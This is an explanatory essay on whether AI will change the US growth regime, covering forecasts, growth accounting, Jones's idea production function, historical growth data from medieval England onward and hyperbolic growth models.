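# Is AI a normal technology? How economists test for a new growth regime with historical data

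## What would it mean, in growth terms, for AI to be a normal technology?

Economic growth is the increase over time in what an economy produces, usually measured as output per person, adjusted for inflation. In the United States, output per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for roughly 150 years. A long period like this, in which the same forces keep growth at a stable rate or following a stable rule, is called a growth regime. Economists disagree about whether artificial intelligence (AI) will end the present one. On the business-as-usual view, AI will continue the trend or raise it only modestly, as earlier major technologies did. Others expect a new regime of much faster growth. The most extreme forecasts are of explosive growth, which usually means 20 to 30 percent a year, about ten times the recent rate.

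Forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth over roughly the decade to 2035 differ widely. In *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025), the economist Tom Cunningham collected estimates and found that most economists expect between 0.1 and 1.5 percentage points a year, while most AI insiders, meaning people who work at AI companies or close to them, expect between 3 and 30. Ten of the fourteen studies in his extended table are at or below 1.5 percentage points. AI Frontiers' commentary *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) gives much the same range, from 0.1 to 30 percent.

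The lowest estimate comes from Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT. He assumes that 20 percent of US work tasks are exposed to AI and that firms can profitably automate 23 percent of those within ten years, or 4.6 percent of all tasks. He expects automation to cut labour costs on those tasks by 27 percent. Since labour makes up a little under 60 percent of costs, the total gain is about 0.7 percent over ten years, or 0.07 percent a year. The highest estimate comes from a model by Epoch, a research group that studies AI trends, in which AI takes over most tasks within two decades and world output grows by 30 percent a year by 2035. Ege Erdil, the lead author, has said that he does not personally predict growth that fast within ten years. Acemoglu's figure is also an average addition to annual growth over a decade, while Epoch's is the growth rate the economy has reached by the end of one.

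The divide between economists and AI insiders is also less clear-cut than it can seem. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, forecasters with a strong track record and the general public. The median respondent in every group expected US GDP to grow by 2.5 percent a year, against 2.0 percent in the usual medium-run forecasts. The median AI company employee's forecast was therefore far below 30 percent. The sample was small, though. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, also titled *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, lists 69 economists and a combined 52 AI industry and policy experts.

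Karger and colleagues also asked economists to forecast growth if AI progress were "rapid", with systems surpassing humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The economists forecast 3.5 percent. That extra point would make the economy about a quarter larger by 2050, but it is far below explosive growth. Karger and colleagues found that most of the variation in experts' long-run forecasts came from differing beliefs about how highly capable AI would affect an economy, whereas Cunningham had argued that forecasters disagree mainly because they expect different things of the technology. If Karger and colleagues are right, better forecasts of AI capabilities would leave most of the dispute unresolved.

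### The claim about normality

The phrase "normal technology" comes from *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term does not imply that the effects will be small. They use it to describe current AI, to predict the foreseeable future and to recommend how to treat the technology. In their view, AI is a tool that people can and should keep under control, and they reject the picture of it as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent. They expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, because new methods, useful applications and adoption each move at their own speed.

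In a guide published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, the two authors say they expect impacts to be gradual even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, and they reject the common reading that they predicted AI would stop improving. They think the limits lie in people's habits, in organisations and in law, and that a more capable model does not remove them. In their view, therefore, disappointment with GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, was no reason to move towards their position, and a breakthrough the next day would have been no reason to move away from it. They allow in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI systems come to improve themselves recursively.

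So the claim is about the pace of diffusion (the spread of a technology through firms and households, including how intensively they use it) and about who stays in control. Neither is a growth rate, so why do growth economists turn the claim into one?

One reason to use growth terms is that the claim that AI is a normal technology is hard to test as originally stated. Narayanan and Kapoor call it very weak, and almost tautological to anyone who shares their view of how technology affects society. A prediction about growth can turn out to be wrong. It can also be based on the past, since national accounts and historians' reconstructions cover the years in which electricity and computers spread. If AI resembles electricity, and the growth trend after electricity was about the same as before, then the trend after AI should be much the same too. Measuring growth also fits Narayanan's own scheme.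 His slides for a World Bank conference, *AI as Normal Technology*, pair each stage of a technology's progress with a way of measuring it: benchmarks for capabilities, studies of users' performance for products, surveys for early adoption, and economic indicators for the last stage, when organisations and institutions adapt.

Defining normal technology in growth terms leaves out a good deal, most obviously whether people control AI. An economy could grow at 2 percent a year while depending on AI systems that nobody can steer, and Narayanan and Kapoor would have to count that as a failure of their thesis. Growth of 5 percent with people firmly in charge would be a much smaller problem for it.

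A growth rate also doesn't show what caused it. Growth might be slow because AI is weak, or because AI is powerful but firms are slow to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor predict only the second case.

Ordinary life can change even if growth stays steady. Narayanan points out that most knowledge work now runs through the internet, which would have sounded crazy at the beginning, yet the effects on productivity were small. He expects most human tasks eventually to consist of specifying what AI should do and controlling it, and he compares this redefinition of work to the industrial revolution. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, in *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, reads him as allowing for a gradual path, over a few decades, to systems that can replace humans in much of their work. Many people would hesitate to call that outcome normal, but growth figures could still look like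 business as usual for a long time.

### What the growth figures measure

Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Output per person is labour productivity multiplied by hours worked per person, so the two can grow at different rates. If labour productivity grows by 2.0 percent and hours per person fall by 0.2 percent, output per person grows by about 1.8 percent. Forecasts of total GDP also include population growth, so a forecast of 2.5 percent GDP growth implies growth per person of less than 2.5 percent whenever the population is rising.

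To find out where growth comes from, economists use the growth-accounting identity:

growth of output = TFP growth + α × growth of capital + (1 − α) × growth of hours worked

Here α is the capital share, the fraction of national income that goes to owners of capital and not to workers. TFP is total factor productivity, the part of output growth that growth in measured labour and capital does not explain. Subtracting the growth of hours from both sides gives the version for labour productivity:

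growth of labour productivity = TFP growth + α × growth of capital per hour

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) puts the labour share in the United States today at 60 percent, which leaves a capital share of 0.4. If labour productivity and capital per hour both grow by 2 percent a year, capital contributes 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 percentage points, and TFP growth is the remaining 1.2. Statisticians can't observe TFP directly and calculate it by subtraction, so every error in measuring output, capital or hours ends up in it.

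If AI adds half a percentage point to TFP growth, bringing it to 1.7 percent, labour productivity growth rises at once to 2.5 percent. But a more productive economy also invests more, and in the long run capital per hour tends to grow as fast as output per hour. Writing *g* for that common rate, the identity becomes *g* = 1.7 + 0.4*g*, so *g* = 1.7 / 0.6, or about 2.8 percent. The half-point increase in TFP growth therefore ends up raising labour productivity growth by more than 0.8 points.

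Economists' forecasts differ partly because some measure TFP growth and others measure labour productivity growth. In 2024 the OECD, the club of mostly rich countries, estimated that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 points a year to US TFP growth, and gave the same result as 0.4 to 0.9 points of labour productivity growth. Cunningham's table puts the TFP version of that estimate in the same column as Goldman Sachs's 1.5 points, which refer to labour productivity. This difference in measures does not explain the gap between 1.5 and 30.

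### Three hypotheses

A level effect is a gain that makes the economy permanently richer but raises growth only as the gain spreads, while a growth effect is a lasting rise in the growth rate. Published forecasts often conflate the two, but the rest of the discussion of AI and growth depends on this distinction.

AI could raise the level of GDP while increasing its growth rate only temporarily. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, projects that AI will raise US GDP by 1.5 percent by 2035, nearly 3 percent by 2055 and 3.7 percent by 2075. The boost to annual growth peaks at 0.2 percentage points in 2032 and then shrinks. Narayanan's slides also describe a one-time gain. If workers use generative AI for 0.5 to 3.5 percent of their hours and get about a quarter more done during those hours, labour productivity rises by 0.125 to 0.875 percent.

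Level effects can be much larger than this and still look unremarkable from year to year. *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (Conversable Economist, 2026) describes an illustrative calculation by the growth economist Charles Jones in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by 19 percent. Spread over twenty years, that increase adds less than one percentage point a year to growth.

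In a **modest lasting rise**, growth moves up, say from 2 to 3 percent, and stays there. Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek combined this with a level effect in 2023. They assumed that AI makes cognitive workers 30 percent more productive and that cognitive work is 60 percent of the economy, which gives a gain of 18 percent over ten years. They then added one point of growth permanently, arguing that the same workers would also innovate faster. Cunningham records their forecast as 2.8 points a year, which is the lasting point plus 1.8 points from the level effect, which would end after the tenth year.

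A permanent rise in growth has weaker theoretical support than its moderate size suggests. Korinek's later paper with Jones and colleagues uses a model in which ideas become harder to find, so a one-time increase in research effort raises the long-run stock of ideas but not its long-run growth rate. Growth could stay at 3 percent permanently only if research input kept growing faster than it used to. In that model, the half-point or full point that AI adds to growth through innovation is also a level effect, so it would eventually fade, though slowly.

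In an accelerating-growth scenario, the growth rate keeps rising instead of settling at a new level. AI raises output, some of the extra output funds more research and automation, and these raise growth again. Growth may then become explosive.

A single very high growth rate would not establish a new growth regime. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, GDP is 32 percent higher than it would have been without AI, and growth reaches 15 percent a year. Yet nearly all of the surge comes from machines taking over existing tasks, while faster innovation contributes well under one percent to labour productivity. The model also leaves out some of the feedback that would keep growth rising. Because the scenario stops in 2030, it is compatible with a very large one-time rise in the level of GDP, after which growth slows again.

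The table shows income per person over 15 years, starting from 100. In the fading level effect, AI gradually makes people 10 percent richer than they would otherwise have been, with the gain spread evenly over ten years. In the accelerating path, growth starts at 2 percent and the rate rises by 15 percent each year (2.0, 2.3, 2.6 and so on). Both paths are illustrations, not forecasts.

| Path | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 15 years | Growth in year 15 |
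|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effect from AI | 110 | 122 | 135 | 2.0% |
| Level effect that fades | 116 | 134 | 148 | 2.0% |
| Lasting rise to 3 percent | 116 | 134 | 156 | 3.0% |
| Accelerating growth | 114 | 149 | 249 | 14.2% |

For the first ten years, the fading level effect and the lasting rise follow nearly the same path, because a 10 percent gain spread over ten years also produces growth of about 3 percent. They diverge only once the gain is complete. After five years, income is lowest on the accelerating path of the three AI paths, so an observer who looked only at income levels would rank the hypotheses in the wrong order. Growth on that path in the fifth year, however, would already be 3.5 percent, slightly higher than on the other two.

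The time income takes to double is a convenient marker for a change of regime. At 2 percent annual growth, income doubles in 35 years, and at 3 percent it doubles in a little over 23. Doubling in 15 years requires average annual growth of 2^(1/15) − 1, or 4.7 percent, so AI would have to add 2.7 percentage points to a trend of 2 percent. Adding 1.5 points, the top of the range for most economists, would leave income 68 percent higher after 15 years. Adding 3 points, the bottom of the insiders' range, would double income in just over 14 years.

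## Why is 150 years of steady growth taken as evidence for business as usual?

The 2 percent trend used as the baseline in those paths is also the main evidence for the business-as-usual view. Charles Jones weighs AI's prospects against that trend in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), an essay for the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. He showed the underlying chart in *AI and Economic Growth* (2025), a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco. It plots US income per person on a ratio scale, where equal distances represent equal percentage changes. Constant percentage growth therefore appears as a straight line, and income stays close to that line throughout.

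Over the 150 years of the chart, Americans adopted electricity, engines, antibiotics, semiconductors, computers and the internet. Several of these are general-purpose technologies, which spread widely, keep improving and prompt further inventions. Americans barely used electricity in 1870, and within about a century it had transformed the economy. Yet none of these visibly raised the long-run growth rate, so business as usual is the natural guess for AI.

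Strategists at BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, also use this argument in their annual outlook, according to a Reuters column. They wrote that steam, electricity and the digital revolution had not lifted US growth above its 2 percent trend. They called breaking that trend "a tall order" but thought it conceivable, because AI might speed up innovation itself.

Jones doesn't endorse the business-as-usual conclusion either. In his essay he calls it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will make growth accelerate, although he expects weak links (tasks that are essential and hard to improve) to delay this. He told his San Francisco audience that spending his career on the chart had biased him towards pessimism, but he was still persuaded that this time could be different, over 25 years if not over five. He considered continued growth along the 2 percent line the worst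 case.

### Computing power and Kurzweil's forecast

Computing is the most striking example in favor of business as usual. Jones points out that a desktop computer today gives its owner about 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive. A 100-million-fold increase over fifty years is growth of about 45 percent a year, while income that grows by 2 percent a year rises by a factor of only 2.7 in the same time. A forecast that output would keep pace with computing would have been too high by a factor of more than 10 million.

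Jones's explanation for the steady growth is that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Falling prices also matter. In his San Francisco talk, he said that the share of US GDP paid to computers rose from about 2.5 to 3.1 percent in the 1990s and has since fallen to about 2 percent. Firms and households bought far more computing power, but its price fell even faster, so computing never became a large part of the economy.

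Some people did predict that information technology would raise growth. The best known is Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist who has influenced several leaders of AI companies. In a 2001 essay, *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, he wrote that the US economy could safely grow faster than 3.5 percent a year, which policymakers then treated as the limit, and that it could reach that pace in less than a year. *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, compares this with real GDP growth from 2002 to 2024. Annual growth exceeded 3.5 percent only in 2004, at the start of the housing bubble, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic. Kurzweil also expected recessions to become shallow and short, but about seven years after his essay, the US entered its deepest recession since the Great Depression.

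Kurzweil acknowledged in a 2024 book that productivity growth had slowed since the 1990s. He suggested that GDP misses most of the value of free digital services and increasingly capable devices. FAI replies that if he is right, the benefits of much more advanced AI may not appear in GDP either, and governments couldn't count on them for tax revenue.

One failed forecast is limited evidence. FAI took the 3.5 percent figure from a single paragraph that Kurzweil left out of later reprints, and for most of the period no AI system could do much research. But the failure does count against his method. Kurzweil was broadly right that computing would keep improving exponentially, but wrong to assume that economic growth would follow. Anyone who infers faster growth directly from AI systems' rising test scores makes the same assumption. FAI also discusses a much bolder forecast by Elon Musk, of double-digit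 growth within 12 to 18 months, which has a deadline no later than the middle of 2027.

### More researchers, same growth

*Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models* (Jones, 1995) begins with an imaginary economist in 1929 who fits a straight line to the logarithm of US income per person from 1880 onwards and extends it to 1987. The forecast is only about 5 percent too high. Growth averaged 1.81 percent a year before 1929 and 1.75 percent from 1929 to 1987, a period that includes the Depression, the Second World War and the arrival of the computer. The historical argument would be stronger if economists knew why growth had been so steady.

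Jones then used this stability to test theories of growth. Some theories imply that a permanent increase in a certain variable permanently raises the growth rate. If such a theory is right and growth has stayed flat, then either the variable has not risen much or something else has cancelled its effect. Leading models at the time, by Paul Romer and others, made the growth rate of knowledge proportional to the number of researchers. The number of scientists and engineers in US research and development rose from under 200,000 in 1950 to almost a million by the late 1980s. If TFP was growing by 1.5 percent a year at the start, these models implied that a fivefold increase in researchers would raise that rate to about 7.5 percent. But US TFP growth showed no clear trend, and in France and Japan it fell while the number of researchers rose.

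A defender of these models could argue that ideas cross borders, so a country's growth need not depend on its own researchers. Jones answered that research effort had risen strongly in all four countries he examined, the fourth being Germany, so treating them as one economy would not change the result.

Jones found something similar for investment. In another group of models, a permanently higher investment rate also means permanently faster growth. Using data for rich countries since 1950, he estimated that permanently raising the share of output invested by one percentage point has only a level effect, making output per person about 1 percent higher in total, with nearly all of the gain arriving within six years.

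These results partly support business as usual, since they show that research effort can increase greatly without raising growth. But they also make the 2 percent trend look less secure, because it took five times as many researchers to keep growth steady.

### The idea production function

In *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995), Jones proposed a modified model that could account for this. Its central equation is an idea production function, which relates new ideas to research effort and to the ideas people already have. In the notation of his later work it is:

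Ȧ = δ × H^λ × A^φ

Here A is the stock of ideas and Ȧ is the number of new ideas added per year. H is research effort, roughly the number of researchers, and δ is a constant that sets how productive they are. The exponent λ (lambda) lies between 0 and 1 and accounts for duplicated research. If λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the number of discoveries, because some of them make the same discoveries. The exponent φ (phi) describes how past discoveries affect new ones. A positive φ means earlier ideas help researchers, and a negative φ means the easy discoveries have already been made. Jones assumes φ is less than 1.

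Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of ideas:

Ȧ/A = δ × H^λ / A^(1−φ)

As A grows, the denominator grows too, so a fixed number of researchers produces a falling growth rate. Growth is steady only if the numerator and the denominator grow equally fast. The numerator grows at λ times the growth rate of H, and the denominator at (1 − φ) times the growth rate of ideas, *g*. Setting the two equal gives *g* = λ × (growth of H) / (1 − φ). In the long run the share of people who work in research can't keep rising, so H can grow no faster than the population. Writing *n* for population growth,

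*g* = λ*n* / (1 − φ)

If A is measured in suitable units, output per person grows at the same rate. Long-run growth in the model is therefore steady, but it depends on a growing supply of researchers, so *g* is zero without population growth.

Jones (2002) estimated λ/(1 − φ) in *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas*. Between 1950 and 1993, US productivity, after allowing for capital and education, grew by 1.46 percent a year, while the number of researchers in five leading economies grew by 4.83 percent a year. The ratio of these rates is 0.30, which means that doubling productivity takes about ten times as many researchers. The workforce of the five countries grew by 1.2 percent a year, so the formula gives long-run growth of 0.30 × 1.2, or less than 0.4 percent a year, whereas actual output per hour grew by 2.0 percent a year.

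Jones attributes the rest to Americans spending more years in school and rich countries moving a growing share of their workers into research. The average American adult had about 8.5 years of schooling in 1950 and 12.5 in 1993, and research employment as a share of all employment in the five countries more than quadrupled. The following version of his breakdown of growth in output per hour treats each component as growing at a constant rate.

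| Source of US growth, 1950–1993 | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| More schooling | 0.63 |
| Larger share of workers in research | 0.97 |
| Growth of the workforce in the five countries | 0.32 |
| Capital and shifts of labour between uses | 0.08 |
| Total | 2.00 |

On this account, 80 percent of the growth came from increases in schooling and in the share of workers doing research, neither of which can rise forever. Each increase raised the level of income but not its long-run growth rate. Because the increases came at a fairly even pace, together they looked like a steady growth rate. Jones titled an earlier version of the paper *The Upcoming Slowdown in U.S. Economic Growth*.

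The exact split depends on the model, but Jones found that even if a quarter of growth came from causes the model leaves out, schooling and research intensity would still account for at least 60 percent. The share of workers doing research could also keep rising for a long time, since by his measure it was less than 1 percent in these countries in 1993.

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb argued more generally that research effort is rising while research productivity falls. Other growth economists explain the same facts with models in which a larger economy has more products to improve. Researchers spread out across those products, and growth stays steady as long as research effort per product does. Steady growth would be more durable in these models than in Jones's account.

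In slides for a May 2026 talk, Jones suggests that the great inventions of the past may have kept growth from slowing, and that AI could be the latest to do so. If he is right, growth without new technology would be lower than 2 percent. Suppose growth would fall to 1 percent without AI, and AI adds one percentage point. Growth would continue at 2 percent, and many people would conclude that AI had made no difference. Likewise, the steady growth in the historical chart doesn't show that electricity added nothing.

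Jones's equation also allows growth to accelerate. The growth of research effort has been limited because all researchers have been people. If AI systems could do everything that researchers do, effort could grow as fast as the supply of computing power. If, for illustration, effort grew 20 percent a year and the ratio stayed at 0.30, ideas would grow by 0.30 × 20, or 6 percent a year. So far, computers and better instruments have automated only some parts of research, and growth has not risen.

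### Which baseline?

Even the 2 percent figure depends on the years chosen. Jones gives average US growth in income per person as 1.75 percent from 1870 to 1929, 2.20 percent in the 1950s and 1960s, and 1.74 percent from 1970 to 1994. He regards a constant trend as only a good first approximation.

The differences are small compared with explosive growth, but they are as large as many forecasts of AI's effect. *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine?* (2025), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, reports that US labour productivity grew 2.3 percent a year from 1947 to 2007 and has grown 1.6 percent a year since. It predicts that AI will bring growth closer to the older rate if AI proves to be a general-purpose technology. If growth returned all the way to 2.3 percent, an hour of work would produce about 7 percent more after ten years than it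 would at the rate since 2007, but productivity would be growing no faster than it did in the six decades before 2007.

A more basic question is whether normal growth means growth by a constant percentage. *Robustness issues and scale effects* (Groth, 2016) distinguishes exponential growth, where a quantity rises by the same percentage each year, from arithmetic growth, where it rises by the same amount. Thomas Philippon's *Additive Growth* (2022) proposes that TFP follows the arithmetic pattern. The next table compares the two patterns for an index that starts at 100 and rises by 2 points in the first year.

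| Year | Exponential: level | Exponential: gain per year | Additive: level | Additive: growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 2.0 | 100 | 2.0% |
| 25 | 164 | 3.3 | 150 | 1.3% |
| 50 | 269 | 5.4 | 200 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 724 | 14.5 | 300 | 0.7% |

If the index stands at 200 in year 50 and grows 1.5 percent that year, it gains 3 points. An economist who expects 2 percent growth would find this disappointing, while one who expects a gain of 2 points would see a gain 50 percent larger than normal. If growth stayed at 2 percent, the index would gain 4 points, which the first economist would report as business as usual and the second as a doubling of the pace.

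No single straight line fits the whole record of US income. Income that grows by 2 percent a year becomes almost twenty times as large in 150 years, but if it rose by the first year's gain every year, it would become only four times as large. The annual gain in income must therefore have increased. Philippon's proposal that growth is additive concerns TFP, however, and income also grows through investment and education, so rapid income growth doesn't refute it. The proposal matters for AI because, if TFP growth is additive, steady percentage growth in TFP would already be a departure from the past.

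### What one country's record can support

The record is also less precise than it looks on the chart. Jones compared US growth in 1880–1929 with growth in 1950–1987 and found a difference of less than a tenth of a percentage point. But growth varies so much from year to year that the 95 percent confidence interval for the change in the underlying rate ran from −1.69 to +1.88 points. Most economists expect AI to raise growth by at most 1.5 points. The test can't rule out that technologies arriving between the two periods raised underlying growth by that much and that bad luck hid the increase.

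Jones could firmly reject the research-based models because they implied a rise in growth from 1.5 to 7.5 percent, and an increase of 6 percentage points is well outside the interval. The US record is therefore good evidence that past technologies did not multiply the growth rate, but much weaker evidence that they did not raise it modestly.

Growth has been less steady in other countries. Jones also looked at fourteen other rich economies and compared their growth in 1900–1929 with 1950–1987. Average growth rose by about 4 percentage points in Japan and by more than 2 in Germany and Italy, then tended to decline. He suggests that these countries grew quickly because they were rebuilding after the Second World War, which would make the change temporary. That explanation is reasonable, and the United States is probably a better guide to the effects of new technology because it was the leading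 economy for most of the period. But it is only one country, and economists chose it partly because its growth has been so smooth.

The 150 years of data contain far fewer than 150 separate tests of whether a major technology changes the growth regime. If electricity, engines, semiconductors and the internet count as four trials, none of which produced an acceleration, Laplace's rule of succession gives a chance of (0 + 1) / (4 + 2), or one in six, that AI, the fifth, will produce one. The rule assumes that the trials are alike and that nothing else is known about the fifth. Anyone who thinks AI could take over research would reject the first assumption, because none of the earlier four could do that.

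## Has the growth regime changed before, and how do we know?

The count of four technologies and no acceleration depends on starting the record around 1870, after the largest known change in growth. For most of history, nobody had seen incomes rise by 2 percent a year for decades. A longer record therefore contains at least one change of regime, but its figures become less reliable the further back it goes.

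The number of times the growth regime has changed depends on whether growth means total output or output per person. Economists who study total output usually count two great accelerations, the spread of farming and the Industrial Revolution. Output per person, the measure behind the 2 percent trend, accelerated sharply only in the Industrial Revolution, because farming let the world support far more people without making them much richer.

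### English wages and the start of growth

Wages and population are among the best-recorded economic quantities in pre-industrial England. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, used them to estimate productivity from 1250 to 1870. Their method relies on the fact that the supply of land was fixed. When more people work the same land, each extra worker adds less, so wages fall, and when a plague kills many workers, wages rise. In the simplest version:

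log wage = constant + log productivity − *s* × log number of workers

To find *s*, Bouscasse and colleagues compared the 1340s with the 1360s. Between them came the Black Death of 1348, which cut the population for reasons unrelated to wages. They skipped the 1350s because a law passed in 1351 was meant to hold wages down. The comparison gives *s* = 0.70, so a 1 percent fall in the number of workers raises wages by about 0.7 percent. They then attribute to productivity any movement in wages that the number of workers doesn't explain. For example, if the population doubles and wages stay the same, productivity must have risen by 2^0.7 − 1, or 62 percent.

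Between 1300 and 1450, plagues halved England's population, and real wages rose substantially. The population then recovered and wages fell. By 1630 both were almost exactly at their 1300 levels. If productivity had grown, the same number of workers would have earned more. Later in the seventeenth century, wages and population began to rise together, which was possible only if productivity was growing.

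Bouscasse and colleagues allowed the average growth rate of productivity to change twice. They estimated the date of the earlier change from the data, allowing it to fall anywhere between 1550 and 1800, but fixed the later one at 1810 to represent the Industrial Revolution. The most likely date for the earlier change, when growth began, is 1600, but this remains uncertain even with centuries of hindsight. The probability that it came before 1640 is 60 percent, rising to 73 percent for before 1680.

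The size of the second change depends heavily on the model:

| What the model includes | Before 1600 | 1600 to 1810 | After 1810 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and labour only | 0% | 4% | 19% |
| Capital and population responses as well | 0% | 3% | 16% |
| Land becoming less important after 1760 | 0% | 2% | 5% |

These growth rates are per decade. Bouscasse and colleagues prefer the last row. Before the steam engine, most energy came from animals, human muscle and firewood, all of which needed land. Coal removed much of that need, so population growth pushed wages down less, and the model can explain rising wages with less productivity growth. On this account, much of the extra growth of the Industrial Revolution came from production needing less land. In the last row, the 95 percent intervals for the two later periods overlap, at 1 to 4 percent and 3 to 8 percent. An earlier draft of *When Did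 Growth Begin?* put the two rates at 3 and 6 percent.

At 5 percent a decade, or about 0.5 percent a year, productivity takes about 140 years to double, so people living through the change could easily have missed it. Real wages fell slightly between 1730 and 1800 because the population grew quickly enough to cancel the gains. The gains from steam were also slow to arrive. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts's finding that they came only after 1830.

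Other methods give somewhat different dates. Philippon models TFP as rising by a constant amount each year and finds that this amount increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. In an older series by Gregory Clark, English productivity was no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth, but Bouscasse and colleagues find that it rose by 96 percent between 1500 and 1850. They trace part of the disagreement to an error in the best-known version of Clark's series. Estimates for the whole world thousands of years earlier deserve a good deal of caution, given how much economists differ about England.

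### Growth that rises with the size of the economy

One reading of the very long record is that there were no separate regimes, only a single rule under which a larger economy grows faster. The simplest equation for this is:

dY/dt = aY^(1+b)

Y is world output, the left-hand side is the amount it grows per year, and a is a positive constant. Dividing both sides by Y gives a growth rate of aY^b. If b is zero, the growth rate is constant, as in the US trend. If b is positive, the growth rate rises as the economy gets larger. For example, if b is 1, doubling the economy doubles its growth rate.

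With a positive b, output becomes infinite at a definite date. Starting from an initial level Y₀, the solution is:

Y^(−b) = Y₀^(−b) − abt

The right-hand side falls by the same amount every year and reaches zero after 1/(b × *g*₀) years, where *g*₀ is the initial growth rate. Y is then infinite, because Y^(−b) cannot be zero for any finite Y.

If b is 0.55, each doubling of output multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.55, or 1.46, so the next doubling takes 68 percent as long. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019. Under this rule, the next doubling would take 13 years, the one after that 9, then 6, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would fit into about 41 years, so output would become infinite around 2060.

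In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to 2,000 years of world population and projected an infinite population on Friday 13 November 2026, a date they evidently chose as a joke. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer gave the pattern a firmer basis with a model and population estimates that go back a million years. In his model, a larger population contains more inventors, and everyone can use what they invent. Better technology then supports more people, who include more inventors. Kremer mostly assumed that income per person stayed at subsistence, so population and output rose together.

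Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, applied the idea to world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. He estimated b at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, while Kremer's estimate for population up to 1960 was 1.22. Both are well above zero, and any positive value leads to infinity. Roodman also added random shocks, so that a plague or a lucky invention could shift all later growth. He hoped this would make infinite output possible but not inevitable, but the median simulated path starting from 2019 reached infinity in 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either side. If the equation is right, the chance of never reaching infinity was about 1 in 10^69.

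In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, his less technical account, Roodman reads the prediction of infinite output as a sign that the world economy is unstable and could grow enormously or collapse. He doesn't expect output to become infinite, since the time innovations take to spread is enough alone to rule that out. He thinks AI is the most plausible route to another economic explosion.

Roodman also tested the equation by fitting it only to the data before a given date and then predicting the next figure. World output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the predictions made from data through 1700, and the figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th. All four figures since 1990 were low compared with the predictions. If output were on a path to infinity in 2047, it would have been growing by more than 6 percent a year in 2019, but growth since 2000 had averaged about 3.7 percent.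 Roodman's work is the best statistical case for one smooth acceleration, but he concluded from these tests that the nineteenth century probably did break with the past.

### A sequence of separate eras

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), the economist Robin Hanson models economic history as a series of eras, each with its own steady growth rate. He fitted world output over two million years with three eras: hunting, farming and industry. Each grew about a hundred times faster than the one before and multiplied world output by a few hundred. Growth appears to accelerate because a faster-growing activity starts out tiny and eventually dominates the total. Hanson found that farming replaced hunting, while industry complemented farming, which made the industrial transition smoother.

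In *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), a short announcement of an early version, Hanson put the present doubling time at 15 years. If each era's doubling time was a hundred times shorter than the last, it was very roughly 1,500 years for farming and 150,000 years for hunting. Another step of the same size would shorten the present doubling time to about eight weeks. Hanson wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new era within the next century, with a doubling time measured in days. In 1996 he had suggested a doubling time of between one month and four years, and a transition within about 50 years.

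The timing comes from counting doublings of output rather than years. Output that grows by a factor of 256 has doubled eight times, which takes 120 years at 15 years per doubling. An era that began in the nineteenth century would therefore be due to end fairly soon.

The estimated chance of another transition depends heavily on whether we count years or doublings of the economy. Two transitions in the last 12,000 years would put the chance of another in any given century at less than 2 percent. But if transitions come once every eight doublings on average, and the economy doubles about five times a century at its recent pace, the chance is a little under one half. The calculation is crude, and two transitions are too few to show which method is right. Counting doublings makes sense if growth itself causes the next transition, for example because a larger economy can fund more research, while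 counting years makes sense if the transitions were accidents.

### What the early figures can show

Garfinkel (2020), in *Does economic history point toward a singularity?*, challenged the case for smooth acceleration, partly because the early figures rest in part on assumptions. In Roodman's series, for example, world output in 10,000 BCE is $1.6 billion, calculated by multiplying an estimated 4 million people by a subsistence income of $400 a year. For most of the period before 1800, estimates of world output mostly reflect estimates of population, which are also uncertain. Roodman quotes Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose historical population estimates are widely used, joking that they had occasionally pulled numbers out of the sky.

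Incomes could also depart from subsistence for a long time. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that English real wages rose by 161 percent between 1270 and 1440, but because people worked fewer days, incomes rose by about 70 percent. The English population data have a different problem. Clark's series before 1540 included assumptions about productivity, so Bouscasse and colleagues had to use an earlier stage of his work to avoid assuming part of their answer.

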